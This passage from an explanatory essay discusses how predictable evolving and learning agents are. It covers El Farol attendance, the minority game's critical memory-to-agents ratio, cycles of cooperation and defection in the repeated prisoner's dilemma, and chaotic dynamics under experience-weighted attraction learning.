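If 100 people each went independently with probability 0.6, the standard deviation of attendance would be the square root of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4, which is 4.9. The standard deviation for the evolving agents was more than three times as large, and the variance was about 13 times as large. That is roughly the variance we would expect if the 100 people had split into eight equal groups and each group had made a single decision. The agents bred their models separately but fitted them all to the same 12 weeks, which probably made many of the forecasts similar.

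Fogel and colleagues tested for cycles, trends and chaos in the technical sense, and found nothing statistically significant. So when they describe the outcome as "chaos and large oscillations", "chaos" means only that attendance was irregular.

The results contradict Arthur less than they seem to. He had claimed that the *mean* converges, and in the new simulation it also became steady, though about four people lower, a modest error. He gave no standard deviation, so we cannot tell how much wider the swings became when the predictors could evolve. The more serious result is that, even with cleverer forecasting, the agents coordinated less well than they would have by drawing lots.

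The study's second finding matters more for forecasting. Fogel and colleagues modelled attendance as a *Markov chain*, in which the probabilities for next week depend only on this week's number. They counted how often each attendance figure in the 300 trials was followed by each possible figure the next week, and used these counts to calculate how often every number from 0 to 100 should occur in the long run. They then ran 300 new trials, and in two statistical tests the attendance in the last week did not differ significantly from the predicted distribution.

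The test shows that the distribution of attendance was stable. The agents bred new models every week for almost 19 years, and nobody could say how many people would come on a given Thursday, but the chance of finding more than 75 people at the bar stayed the same. The test doesn't show that attendance depends only on the previous week. The long-run frequencies of a chain fitted this way are almost the same as those in the original data, so a simple count of past attendance would have predicted the new trials about equally well.

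Weekly attendance kept fluctuating, but its distribution settled, so a forecaster can find a usable regularity even with Holland's perpetual novelty of rules. The forecaster has to watch the system first, and the attendance counts would be of little help if the bar moved to a room that held 40.

### The minority game

In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the bar problem to a simpler form that lets us predict which conditions make attendance swing widely. An odd number of agents each choose side A or side B, and everyone on the smaller side wins a point. The agents learn which side won, but not how many chose each side.

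An agent's *memory*, m, is the number of past rounds it takes into account. With a memory of three there are eight possible histories, from AAA to BBB, where each letter is the side that won a round. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each history. Since each of the eight entries can be A or B, there are 2⁸ = 256 strategies. In general there are 2ᵐ histories and 2 to the power of 2ᵐ strategies.

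Each agent receives a few strategies at random, typically two, and keeps them throughout. After every round, each strategy that would have chosen the winning side gains a virtual point, whether or not the agent used it. The agent plays its strategy with the most points. This is Arthur's learning rule in a simpler setting.

Kets defends giving agents random tables instead of sensible rules by arguing that no rule in this game is sensible in itself. For example, "switch after losing" works if enough other players stay put after losing, but if enough of them switch, then staying put works.

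Researchers measure how well the crowd coordinates by its *volatility*, defined here as the variance of the difference in size between the two sides, divided by the number of agents. If every agent tosses a coin, the volatility is 1. Coin tossing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses the same mixed strategy, so a forecaster who assumes equilibrium and treats all agents alike would predict a volatility of 1. Among 101 coin tossers, the winning side has 46 or 47 members on average. The best possible split, 50 against 51, gives 50 winners and a volatility of about 0.01.

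### One ratio and three memories

Challet and Zhang simulated 1,001 players with memories of 6, 8 and 10, and found that the fluctuations became smaller as memory grew. They concluded that players with longer memories cope better with one another, but this turned out to hold for only part of the range of memory lengths.

In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo simulated games with 11 to 1,001 agents. They found that volatility depends on the agents' memory, m, and their number, N, almost entirely through the ratio 2ᵐ/N, which is therefore a control parameter. For example, 101 agents with a memory of 5 and 203 agents with a memory of 6 should have about the same volatility, because both have a ratio of about 0.32.

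When the ratio is very small, volatility is far above 1. As the ratio rises, volatility drops below 1, reaches a minimum, and then slowly climbs back towards 1. Savit and colleagues found the minimum at a ratio near 0.5, but they had tried only whole-number memories. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues found a way to simulate fractional memories and revised the estimate to about a third.

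Marsili, Challet and Zecchina then derived the critical value mathematically in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, for a slightly simplified game with infinitely many agents. It is approximately S/2 − 0.6626, where S is the number of strategies per agent, or 0.3374 for two strategies. At this value the game has a *phase transition*, a sharp change from one kind of behaviour to another, as when water freezes.

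For 101 agents with two strategies each, the ratio works out as follows:

| Memory | Histories | Ratio | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | Large crowds, much worse than coin tossing |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | Near the minimum, better than coin tossing |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | Slightly better than coin tossing |

The exact value for an infinite crowd, a ratio of 0.3374, locates the minimum in this game to within one round of memory. With 101 agents, that ratio corresponds to 34 histories, or a memory just above 5. In the simulations by Savit and colleagues, the best whole-number memory was 6, and Manuca and colleagues placed the minimum between 5.2 and 5.7, a ratio between 0.36 and 0.51.

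### Why short memories produce crowds

With a memory of 2, there are only 16 strategies. The 101 agents hold 202 copies between them, an average of about 13 per strategy. Savit and colleagues explain what happens by following one history through the game.

Suppose the last two winners were A and then B. The first time this happens, the agents have no reason to prefer either side, so they split roughly evenly. If B wins, every strategy that picks B after this history gains a point.

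The second time it occurs, the strategies that answer B are ahead. About a quarter of the agents hold two strategies that answer A, so they have to choose A. Another quarter hold two that answer B. The remaining half hold one of each and now follow the one that answers B. About three quarters of the agents, or 76 out of 101, therefore choose B, and A wins with 25.

Strategies that answer A now gain a point, so the scores are level again. The third time the history occurs, the agents split evenly, and the fourth time they crowd together again. The same thing happens after each of the four histories.

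The figure of 76 applies when nothing else separates the scores of an agent's two strategies, but the strategies also gain points at different times after other histories. Manuca and colleagues show that this breaks up the crowds as memory grows, because more histories occur between appearances of AB, making the two strategies less likely to still be within a point of each other.

This kind of crowding gets worse with more agents. In a game with a memory of 3, quadrupling the number of agents makes the typical fluctuation four times as large, but only twice as large if the agents choose by tossing coins.

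The crowding also removes any pattern that the agents could use. A and B win equally often after each history, so none of their strategies can be right more than half the time. Savit and colleagues found that in a game with a memory of 4, the last four winners contained no information about the next one, though the last five did. They compare this to an efficient market, in which traders have already exploited all the public information. But an outsider who counted how often each history had occurred, and noted which side won after it last time, could still profit, because the side that wins after an odd-numbered occurrence loses after the next one.

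### Why longer memories stop helping

A memory of 5 allows more than four billion strategies, so two of the 101 agents will hardly ever hold the same one. Strategies already outnumber agents at a memory of 3, which allows 256, but crowding ends later because different strategies can behave alike. Two strategies whose tables differ in only one of their 32 rows make the same choice 31 times out of 32, if all histories are equally common.

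According to Kets, the important quantity is the number of strategies that are either unrelated to one another or exactly opposed, which grows in proportion to 2ᵐ. Near the critical ratio, there are enough of these strategies for the agents to spread out. About as many agents then follow a given strategy as follow its opposite, so their choices cancel, even though each agent is only trying to win.

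Many of the agents near the minimum also stop switching strategies, because one of their two strategies stays permanently ahead. Kets calls these players "frozen", though they still change sides from round to round as the history changes. No agents freeze in the crowded regime, where the total is less steady.

With a memory of 10, each strategy prescribes a choice for each of 1,024 histories. An agent can't use only part of a strategy, so if it picks one that has done well after some histories, it must also accept arbitrary choices after all the others. A hundred agents with two strategies each can't coordinate so that their choices cancel out after so many histories. They end up acting almost independently, and volatility approaches 1 from below.

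### Where the equilibrium went

The ratio also determines whether the agents' initial beliefs affect the long-run outcome. Marsili and colleagues proved that above the critical value their model has only one long-run state, which the agents reach whatever they believed at the start. Below it, the model has many such states, and the initial beliefs determine which one the agents reach. So a forecaster who knows that the ratio is above the critical value doesn't need to know the agents' initial beliefs.

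The exact solution agrees well with simulations of 101 agents above the transition. Below it, in the crowded regime, agents who always switch at once to their best-scoring strategy produce much higher volatility than the solution predicts, so the account of this regime relies on simulations and the step-by-step argument above. How fast agents react matters only in this regime. Kets reports that fluctuations there are smaller when agents sometimes play a lower-scoring strategy, because the randomness stops them from overreacting together.

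Marsili and colleagues also explained why the agents fail to reach one of the equilibria in which 50 choose one side and 51 the other. Suppose 51 agents are on side A and 50 on side B, so B wins. An agent on side A gives a point to its unused strategy if that strategy would have sent it to B. But if the agent had gone to B, B would have had 51 agents and lost. The agent ignores its own effect on the result, so it overrates the strategies it isn't using and keeps switching.

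Agents that fully account for their own effect on the outcome reach a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. In the crowded regime, even a tiny bonus for the strategy an agent is already using substantially lowers volatility. Kets adds that most standard learning processes, including replicator dynamics, converge to the game's pure equilibria.

This is strong evidence against a general reading of Arthur's and Holland's argument. The agents in the minority game fluctuate forever because their learning rule contains a particular mistake, not simply because they are all learning at once.

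Real people may make the mistake of ignoring their own effect on the total, since each agent's effect is tiny. Marsili and colleagues note that financial models usually assume traders have no effect on prices. But they doubt that people would keep making this mistake in the crowded regime, where every strategy starts to fail as soon as its owner adopts it, an experience they compare to Murphy's law.

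### When memory itself can change

The agents so far could not acquire new strategies. Challet and Zhang also regularly replaced the worst player with a copy of the best one, changing one of the copy's strategies for a new one. The fluctuations became smaller and then levelled off. When the copies were left unchanged, the population filled up with copies of one player and the fluctuations were enormous.

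They then let the copies gain or lose a round of memory. The average memory started at 2, rose for a while and then levelled off, at a higher value for 1,001 players than for 101. The players had moved away from the crowded regime without anyone directing them. Savit and colleagues suspected that some kinds of evolution would do this and bring the system close to the critical ratio.

Later work partly supports this account. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* reports that the results change substantially when strategies can evolve. Its sequel, *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces*, reports that the scaling structure remains but the curve has a different shape. The existence of a control parameter is therefore more robust than the value 0.34. The parameter is also harder to use when agents can change their memories, because a forecaster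 must then predict the ratio as well as its effects.

### People in the game

Experimenters have had people play several games of this kind. In the experiments that Kets reviews, players quickly brought the total close to the Nash equilibrium, although most of them did not play equilibrium strategies. Arthur's simulation also produced an average close to equilibrium without the individual agents being in equilibrium. In one set of experiments, telling players what the others had chosen sometimes lowered their average earnings.

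People also adopt opposed strategies. Kets describes experiments in which participants repeatedly chose between two roads. Some changed roads after meeting congestion, while others stayed because they expected everyone else to change. Each rule made sense only because other people were following the opposite one. The simulated agents cancel one another in the same way.

*Instability and Information* (2015) describes group experiments with an extended minority-type game in which the players' choices move a price. Bubbles appeared, and very large price changes were more common than they would be under a bell curve. Periods of high volatility also clustered together, though less clearly. The same patterns appeared in groups of programs with simple strategies and in groups that mixed people and programs. These were early results from experiments still under way. They suggest that simple rules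 are enough to produce the patterns, but not that the people were using the same rules.

None of this shows that a crowd of people has a phase transition at a particular memory length. *The Interactive Minority Game* comes closest to the original set-up, with one person playing online against 94 programs whose memory depends on the level of the game. It can measure how well a person does in each regime, but one player in 95 hardly affects the volatility, so the programs determine which regime the game is in. In a game with only human players, an experimenter could control how many past results appear on the screen, but not how many of them people use or how many strategies they consider. The critical ratio depends on both.

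## Co-evolving strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The agents in the minority game learn only which side the crowd chose. Two agents who meet repeatedly can also reward or punish each other, so a strategy's success depends on which others it meets. Strategies *co-evolve* when they are all changing and the success of each depends on the others. Researchers have often studied co-evolution with a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

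Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, a page in the documentation of the Axelrod software library, gives these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single game, although both players would earn more if they both cooperated.

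Repetition makes cooperation possible if the players don't know which round will be the last. If they knew, they would both defect in that round, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Modellers therefore usually assume a fixed chance of another round after each one. A chance of 0.9 gives an average of ten rounds.

*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In a game with an average of ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players expect 30 points each. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat expects 14, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. Alternating between defecting and cooperating earns about 26. No strategy earns more than 30 against tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium, and with these payoffs it remains one as long as the chance of another round is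 at least two thirds.

Always defecting is also an equilibrium, as are infinitely many other strategies with different amounts of cooperation, so predicting that players will reach an equilibrium rules out very little.

### Axelrod's two experiments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of this game. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries and a random program, and a second with 62 entries. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) used Holland's genetic algorithm to see which strategies would evolve if no person wrote them.

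Each strategy could base its move on the previous three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, each C or D, gives a move for every history. Six more letters specify the three rounds assumed to have come before the game began. The resulting 70-letter strings can encode about 10²¹ strategies.

In the first experiment, the strategies played against eight fixed programs from the second tournament. Axelrod chose these eight because a strategy's scores against them accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in tournament scores. Each of his 40 runs started with 20 random strings and lasted 50 generations, with games of 151 moves.

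In most runs the population evolved to resemble tit-for-tat, making the same choice as it 95 per cent of the time. But in 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat. Strategies in these populations defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to test whether the opponent could be exploited. They then exploited one of the eight programs and went back to cooperating with most of the others. When Axelrod gave each offspring one parent instead of two, only five of 40 runs did as well.

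These strategies succeeded because their opponents could not change. Axelrod pointed out that if successful programs became more common, the exploited program would become rarer and its exploiters would lose the source of their advantage. He considered these strategies highly adapted to one environment and probably not very robust in others.

In the second experiment, each of the 20 strategies in the population played the other 19. Axelrod ran this version ten times. Cooperation typically fell at first, because few of the random strategies responded to what their opponents did, and defecting is the best reply to an unresponsive player. After about ten or twenty generations, cooperation began to recover as strategies that reciprocated emerged and spread. These strategies earned a lot from one another without losing much to defectors.

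Ten runs are reasonable evidence for the direction of change, but they can't show whether the recovery lasts. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes Axelrod's simulations as already showing cycles in which cooperation collapses, but Axelrod's own account contains only the initial fall and one recovery. Only much longer runs could show whether cooperation collapses again.

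Axelrod noticed that some letters in a string hardly matter because the histories they cover rarely occur. These letters can settle at arbitrary values that differ from run to run, which helps to explain later collapses. If all players always cooperate, and assume cooperation before the first move, they use only one of the 64 letters. A mutation can then remove the instruction to punish a defector without affecting play until a defector arrives.

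### Longer memories and small machines

In Kristian Lindgren's 1991 model, strategies could mutate to have longer memories of past moves, and players sometimes made mistakes. The populations had long stable periods that ended in sudden turnovers. García and van Veelen report that Lindgren's strategies had memories of up to five moves and that his runs lasted up to 90,000 generations, compared with 50 in Axelrod's.

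A longer memory need not change behaviour at first. Tit-for-tat ignores its own last move, but a modeller can also write it as a table that includes that move. Mutations can then change its responses one at a time:

| Own last move | Other's last move | Tit-for-tat | After one mutation | After two mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | C | C |
| C | D | D | D | D |
| D | C | C | D | D |
| D | D | D | D | C |

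The strategy in the last column is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and switches after earning 0 or 1. It corrects mistakes that tit-for-tat perpetuates. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. Over a very long game with rare mistakes, all four outcomes become equally common, and each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the round after the accident and then return to cooperation.

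Win-stay, lose-shift also has a weakness, which is that it cooperates every other round with a player who always defects. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which in an endless game averages 3 points per round, the same as each of two cooperators earns. When the game may end after any round, the defector has a small advantage because the 5 comes first. But if the reward for exploiting a cooperator is 4 instead of 5, the defector does worse than the cooperators whenever the chance of another round is above one half. A strategy's success can therefore depend on a single payoff as well as on the other strategies present.

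Other modellers replaced tables with *finite automata*, machines with a list of internal states. Each state specifies a move and the next state for each move the opponent could make. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A two-state machine can also cooperate until the opponent's first defection and then defect forever, so it can still react to that defection after any fixed-length memory would have lost it.

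In 1993, David Fogel evolved 100 automata with up to eight states each. Cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, though García and van Veelen note that the runs were too short to show whether cooperation would later collapse. They also report that many kinds of behaviour could sustain cooperation in Fogel's study, and that John Miller's 1996 study had a similar result.

In *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Miller used a genetic algorithm to evolve automata that received either perfect or imperfect reports of their opponents' moves. The evolved strategies differed significantly between the two conditions. A forecaster would therefore need to know how reliably players observe one another, even if the payoffs and the genetic algorithm stayed the same.

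### How cooperation collapses and returns

A small example shows how a population can move from cooperation to defection without any player making a mistake. With a 0.9 chance of another round, the strategy in each row expects these total payoffs:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
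| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat. A lone defector earns 14 while the others earn 30, so defectors cannot invade. But a mutant that always cooperates also earns 30. Selection neither favours nor opposes this *neutral* mutant, so its share of the population can rise or fall by chance.

If unconditional cooperators reach a share c, a new defector expects 50c + 14(1 − c), or 14 + 36c. This exceeds 30 when c is above 4/9. So defectors can invade once more than about 44 per cent of the population has stopped retaliating, although nobody's behaviour has visibly changed until then.

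The defectors then spread mainly at the expense of the unconditional cooperators, who score nothing against them. The outcome depends on how many tit-for-tat players survive. In a mixture of only tit-for-tat players and defectors, tit-for-tat does better and recovers directly if its share is above one in 17, or about 6 per cent. Otherwise defection takes over.

A single tit-for-tat player can't reverse the takeover, because it earns 9 among defectors who earn 10 from one another. Enough reciprocators may accumulate by chance to reverse it. García and van Veelen describe another route, which starts with a neutral mutant called *suspicious tit-for-tat*. It defects first and then copies its opponent. Among defectors it always defects, so it earns the same as they do and can spread without being selected against.

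The next mutant cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, it earns nothing in the first round, but its opponent copies the cooperative move and the two cooperate from then on, giving the mutant an average score of 27 points. Without the second cooperative move, it would copy the opponent's opening defection, and the two would alternate between cooperating and defecting. Its average score against a player who always defects is only 8.1 points, so it can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about a tenth of the population.

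### Why no equilibrium is safe

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, in a population that uses it, every rare mutant does worse than the rest. It is *neutrally stable* if no rare mutant does better, though some may do equally well. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no evolutionarily stable strategy but infinitely many neutrally stable ones.

A neutrally stable strategy may still be vulnerable to an *indirect invasion*, in which a neutral mutant spreads by chance and gives a second mutant an advantage it would otherwise lack. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) introduced the distinction between neutrally stable strategies that resist such invasions and those that do not.

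*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be invaded indirectly if the chance of another round is high enough. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into the population and creates a selective advantage for a second mutant. The theorem covers defection as well as cooperation, and it also applies to other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

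The theorem proves that an exit always exists, but it doesn't establish how soon a population will find it. Neutral mutants take over about as often per generation in a large population as in a small one, because two effects cancel. The descendants of any one neutral mutant are less likely to take over in a larger population, with a one in 1,000 chance in a population of 1,000, but a larger population also produces proportionately more mutants.

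García and van Veelen tested the theorem by evolving automata with no limit on the number of states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change a move, or change which state came next. The runs they show used populations of 512 and 1,024, a 0.75 chance of another round, a mutation probability of one in 10,000 and a payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator. Average payoffs rose and fell as the populations moved between cooperation and defection.

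Mutants constantly enter these populations and usually disappear, so the modellers had to decide when a population had left an equilibrium. They counted it as playing one strategy while at least 90 per cent of its members used that strategy. They also wrote an algorithm that computes the best reply to any automaton and used it to check whether the prevailing strategy was a Nash equilibrium, which it nearly always was in large populations. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

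These populations reach equilibria repeatedly and spend most of their time in them, which fits poorly with Holland's "never". His later view that steady states are short-lived fits better, though some equilibria last a long time. A forecaster who predicts a Nash equilibrium will usually be right, but won't know which one or how much cooperation it involves.

### What remains predictable

The order of the changes is easier to forecast than their timing. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* analyses four strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect, and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of what the opponent just did. In the paper's model, the whole population plays one strategy at a time, and the paper calculates the probability that each possible mutant takes over.

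There are two likely paths. In the shorter one, tit-for-tat replaces defectors, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tat, and defectors then return. In the longer one, anti-tit-for-tat replaces the unconditional cooperators before defectors return. Removing anti-tit-for-tat changes the overall pattern only slightly. A forecaster who sees unconditional cooperation spreading therefore has good reason to expect defectors to return, either directly or after a period of anti-tit-for-tat.

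The same calculation gives the long-run share of time the population spends playing each strategy. In one case with 100 players, weak selection and a 1 per cent error rate, the most common strategy is always defecting. These shares are a distribution forecast, like the stable attendance frequencies at El Farol, but the modeller can derive them from the rules without watching the system first.

The chance of another round affects both halves of the cycle. With the original payoffs, the thresholds in the three-strategy example are:

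| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Unconditional cooperators needed before defectors can invade tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat needed to displace defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 47% | 3% |

Longer games protect cooperation to some extent, but the first threshold never rises above one half, however long the game lasts. The second threshold keeps falling towards zero as the game gets longer. In this example, longer games therefore do more to make cooperation easier to restore than to make it harder to destroy.

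Population size matters partly because selection depends on relative success. With only two players, lowering the opponent's score helps a player as much as raising their own. Small populations and short games therefore favour strategies for outscoring the opponent, while large populations and long relationships favour strategies that promote mutual cooperation and retaliate when exploited.

The effect of mutation is less obvious, since new strategies can undermine cooperation or restore it. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, studied a version of the game in which a player pays a cost to give the other a benefit. When strategies remember only one round, high cooperation usually requires the benefit to be at least twice the cost. They found that intermediate mutation rates produced high cooperation even when the benefit was only slightly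 larger than the cost. One reason is that mutation keeps the population diverse, which makes defection less stable.

In some models, a change in these conditions replaces one long-run outcome with another. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, evolved strategies whose genes were probabilities of cooperating after each kind of past play. Their populations moved towards either a cooperative or a defecting attractor, depending on mutation rate, memory and the rate at which new players replaced old ones. These are control parameters, like the ratio of histories to agents in the minority game. Unlike García and van Veelen's populations, these approached a fixed point, so a forecaster can't assume that every evolving population will cycle.

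### How much depends on the modeller

Someone who builds a simulation has to decide which strategies can exist and which mutations can produce them, and critics can reasonably object that these decisions determine the result. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, make this objection to the familiar trio of tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect. The trio leaves out other strategies that need only the opponent's last move, and two of its three strategies can sustain cooperation.

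García and Traulsen compared long-run cooperation under different sets of strategies. Models with only three strategies overestimated cooperation, although adding all the missing ones had only a modest effect. Strategies that a modeller would normally discard also mattered. For example, a strategy that cooperates once and then always defects can become about as common as always defecting. But when selection is very strong, tit-for-tat and always defect are again the most common.

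The level of cooperation can depend on how likely each mutation is, even when the set of strategies stays the same. Many models assume that a mutant is equally likely to have any strategy, but in biology some mutations are much more likely than others. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this assumption with other reasonable ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game with punishment, and cooperation fell in both.

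Models also give conflicting results on whether errors make evolved strategies simpler or more complex. In Ioannou (2011), *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, the evolved machines become simpler as errors become more likely. In simulations that measured complexity by the length of a strategy's memory, noise promoted more complex strategies.

The evidence that populations keep changing is stronger, because the theorem does not depend on a particular list of strategies. García and van Veelen proved that automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired, so their simulations explore a very broad space. Van Veelen, García, Rand and colleagues also allowed every finite automaton as a mutant in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), and also found cycles. García and van Veelen argue that cleverer strategies would not end the cycles, because those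 strategies would have neutral mutants too.

Strategies may not be exactly neutral in practice. Real players make mistakes, which expose differences between strategies that otherwise behave alike, and complicated strategies may take more effort to use. In the tit-for-tat example, both effects favour unconditional cooperators, who avoid the long exchanges of retaliation that follow a mistake and don't have to keep track of what the other player did. They can then replace tit-for-tat by selection instead of drift, which still opens the way to defectors.

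*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) showed that if more complex strategies cost more, always defecting becomes the only evolutionarily stable strategy. But when these costs are small enough, "almost neutral" mutants can still drift in and lead the population out of full defection.

The arrangement of the players can matter as much as their strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models* (1997) includes a game with a fixed number of rounds, whose only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. When the players are arranged in space, the population usually doesn't evolve towards that equilibrium, so a forecast based on the payoffs alone would usually be wrong.

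A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a population with enough possible mutants will not keep one strategy forever. The order in which strategies replace one another is less certain, because it depends on which mutants can appear. The share of time spent cooperating is the most sensitive of the three to the strategy set and mutation scheme, so a figure from one simulation needs testing under others before anyone applies it elsewhere.

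Outside a simulation, the full set of strategies may be unknown. García and Traulsen (2025) raise this problem for artificial agents, which may meet agents with a different internal design and different ways to deviate. They think companies are unlikely to fully disclose the algorithms of commercial agents. A designer could therefore test an agent against every known strategy and still miss one that undermines cooperation.

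## When learning players settle and when they cycle or become chaotic

Populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma keep changing because mutation introduces new strategies. Two players with a fixed list of moves can also keep changing how they play forever, just by learning which moves give higher payoffs. To find out how common this is, researchers have applied one flexible learning rule to many games, most with randomly drawn payoffs.

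### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho introduced the rule, called *experience-weighted attraction*, to describe how people learn in laboratory games. Each player keeps a score, or *attraction*, for every move and plays the moves with higher attractions more often. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, used a simplified version with two equations:

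new attraction of a move = (1 − α) × old attraction + the move's expected payoff against the other player's current mix

probability of a move = e^(β × its attraction) ÷ the sum of e^(β × attraction) over all moves

The *memory loss* α lies between 0 and 1. A payoff from ten updates ago keeps 35 per cent of its original weight if α is 0.1, but 0.1 per cent if α is 0.5.

The *intensity of choice* β determines how strongly a player favours moves with higher attractions. Suppose a player starts with equal attractions in rock-paper-scissors, against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, paper has an expected payoff of 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. After one update, the player chooses paper 42 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 92 per cent if β is 10.

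With no memory loss, each update multiplies a move's probability by e^(β × payoff) and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. When the updates are small, this is replicator dynamics.

If play settles, each move's attraction loses as much at every update as it gains, so it equals the move's payoff divided by α. The probabilities at a fixed point therefore depend on β and α only through their ratio, and they needn't form a Nash equilibrium. For example, in the version of matching pennies where Even wins seven pennies when both players show heads, Even settles at 72 per cent heads and Odd at 29 per cent if α and β are both 0.1. The Nash equilibrium is 50 per cent for Even and 20 per cent for Odd. Even deviates from it in the same direction as people do in the laboratory.

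Forgetting helps play to settle. In ordinary matching pennies, it pulls both players back towards choosing each side half the time, while their responses to each other carry them round that point and away from it. Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the players' distance from it by √((1 − α)² + β²), so they approach it if this number is below 1. When β is 0.1, play settles if memory loss is just over half a per cent. When β is 0.5, memory loss must be more than 13 per cent, and when β is above 1, no amount of forgetting makes play settle.

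### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002) that even a game as simple as rock-paper-scissors can produce chaos when players learn without forgetting. They simulated two players who learn by replicator dynamics, and varied the payoffs for a tie. One player gained a set amount from every tie and the other lost the same amount, so the game remained zero-sum.

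One example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot. The audience prefers sport to news, news to drama, and drama to sport. If both companies show the same kind of programme, one of them does it better.

Sato and colleagues report simulations of rock-paper-scissors from five starting points. All the paths were regular when a tie was worth nothing, but three were chaotic when a tie was worth a quarter of a win, and four when it was worth half. Starting points that lead to chaos lie so close to ones that lead to regular paths that a forecaster who knows the starting point only approximately can't tell which kind will follow. None of the paths approaches the Nash equilibrium, where each player chooses each move a third of the time.

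The average payoff on every path still equals the equilibrium payoff, so a forecast based on the equilibrium would be right about the players' long-run earnings. Their payoffs do, however, vary more from step to step than they would at equilibrium.

The pattern changes when the game is no longer zero-sum. If ties produce a combined loss for the two players, each player cycles from rock to paper to scissors and stays near each move for longer every time. If ties produce a combined gain, the players follow the same order, but the time they spend near each move varies irregularly.

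Sato and colleagues argue that regular cycles shouldn't survive among intelligent players. If a player's behaviour followed a regular cycle, an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate could exploit it, which would give the player a reason to abandon the cycle. Chaotic behaviour is much harder to exploit, so they conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at a Nash equilibrium or in chaos.

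### Fifty moves each

To find out how common chaos is, Galla and Farmer drew games at random. The two players in a game had 50 moves each. Every pair of moves gave each player a randomly chosen payoff, and the payoffs stayed fixed while the players learned. A player's probabilities of choosing the 50 moves must add up to 1, so the state of play consists of 49 + 49 = 98 changing quantities.

They varied the memory loss and the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At a correlation of −1, whatever one player wins the other loses. At 0, one player's payoff gives no information about the other's. They didn't simulate positive correlations, where the players' interests tend to agree, but Sanders and colleagues did in later work. Together the two studies give this map:

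| | Players forget quickly | Players forget slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | One fixed point | Chaos |
| Shared interests | One fixed point | One of many fixed points |

"Quickly" and "slowly" refer to the ratio α/β. Limit cycles are common near the boundaries, especially where the payoffs are uncorrelated. Chaos occupies a large region of this map, although Holland thought it was only occasionally influential.

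In the top row, chaos can arise with shorter memories when players' interests are only partly opposed. In Galla and Farmer's simulations, zero-sum games were the most likely to settle and games with uncorrelated payoffs the least likely. The most complicated chaos appeared among players with long memories at a payoff correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer write that they don't understand why.

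Chaotic players use a given move in bursts. In one example, a move was highly probable for short periods and almost never used in between, when its probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷². In some games, play followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point. An observer could therefore mistake such a game for one that never settles.

### Why past data stop helping

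A forecaster who doesn't know the players' learning rule but has a long record of their play can find a past moment that closely resembles the present and predict that what happened next will happen again. This works well for a limit cycle, because the players soon return to almost the same state.

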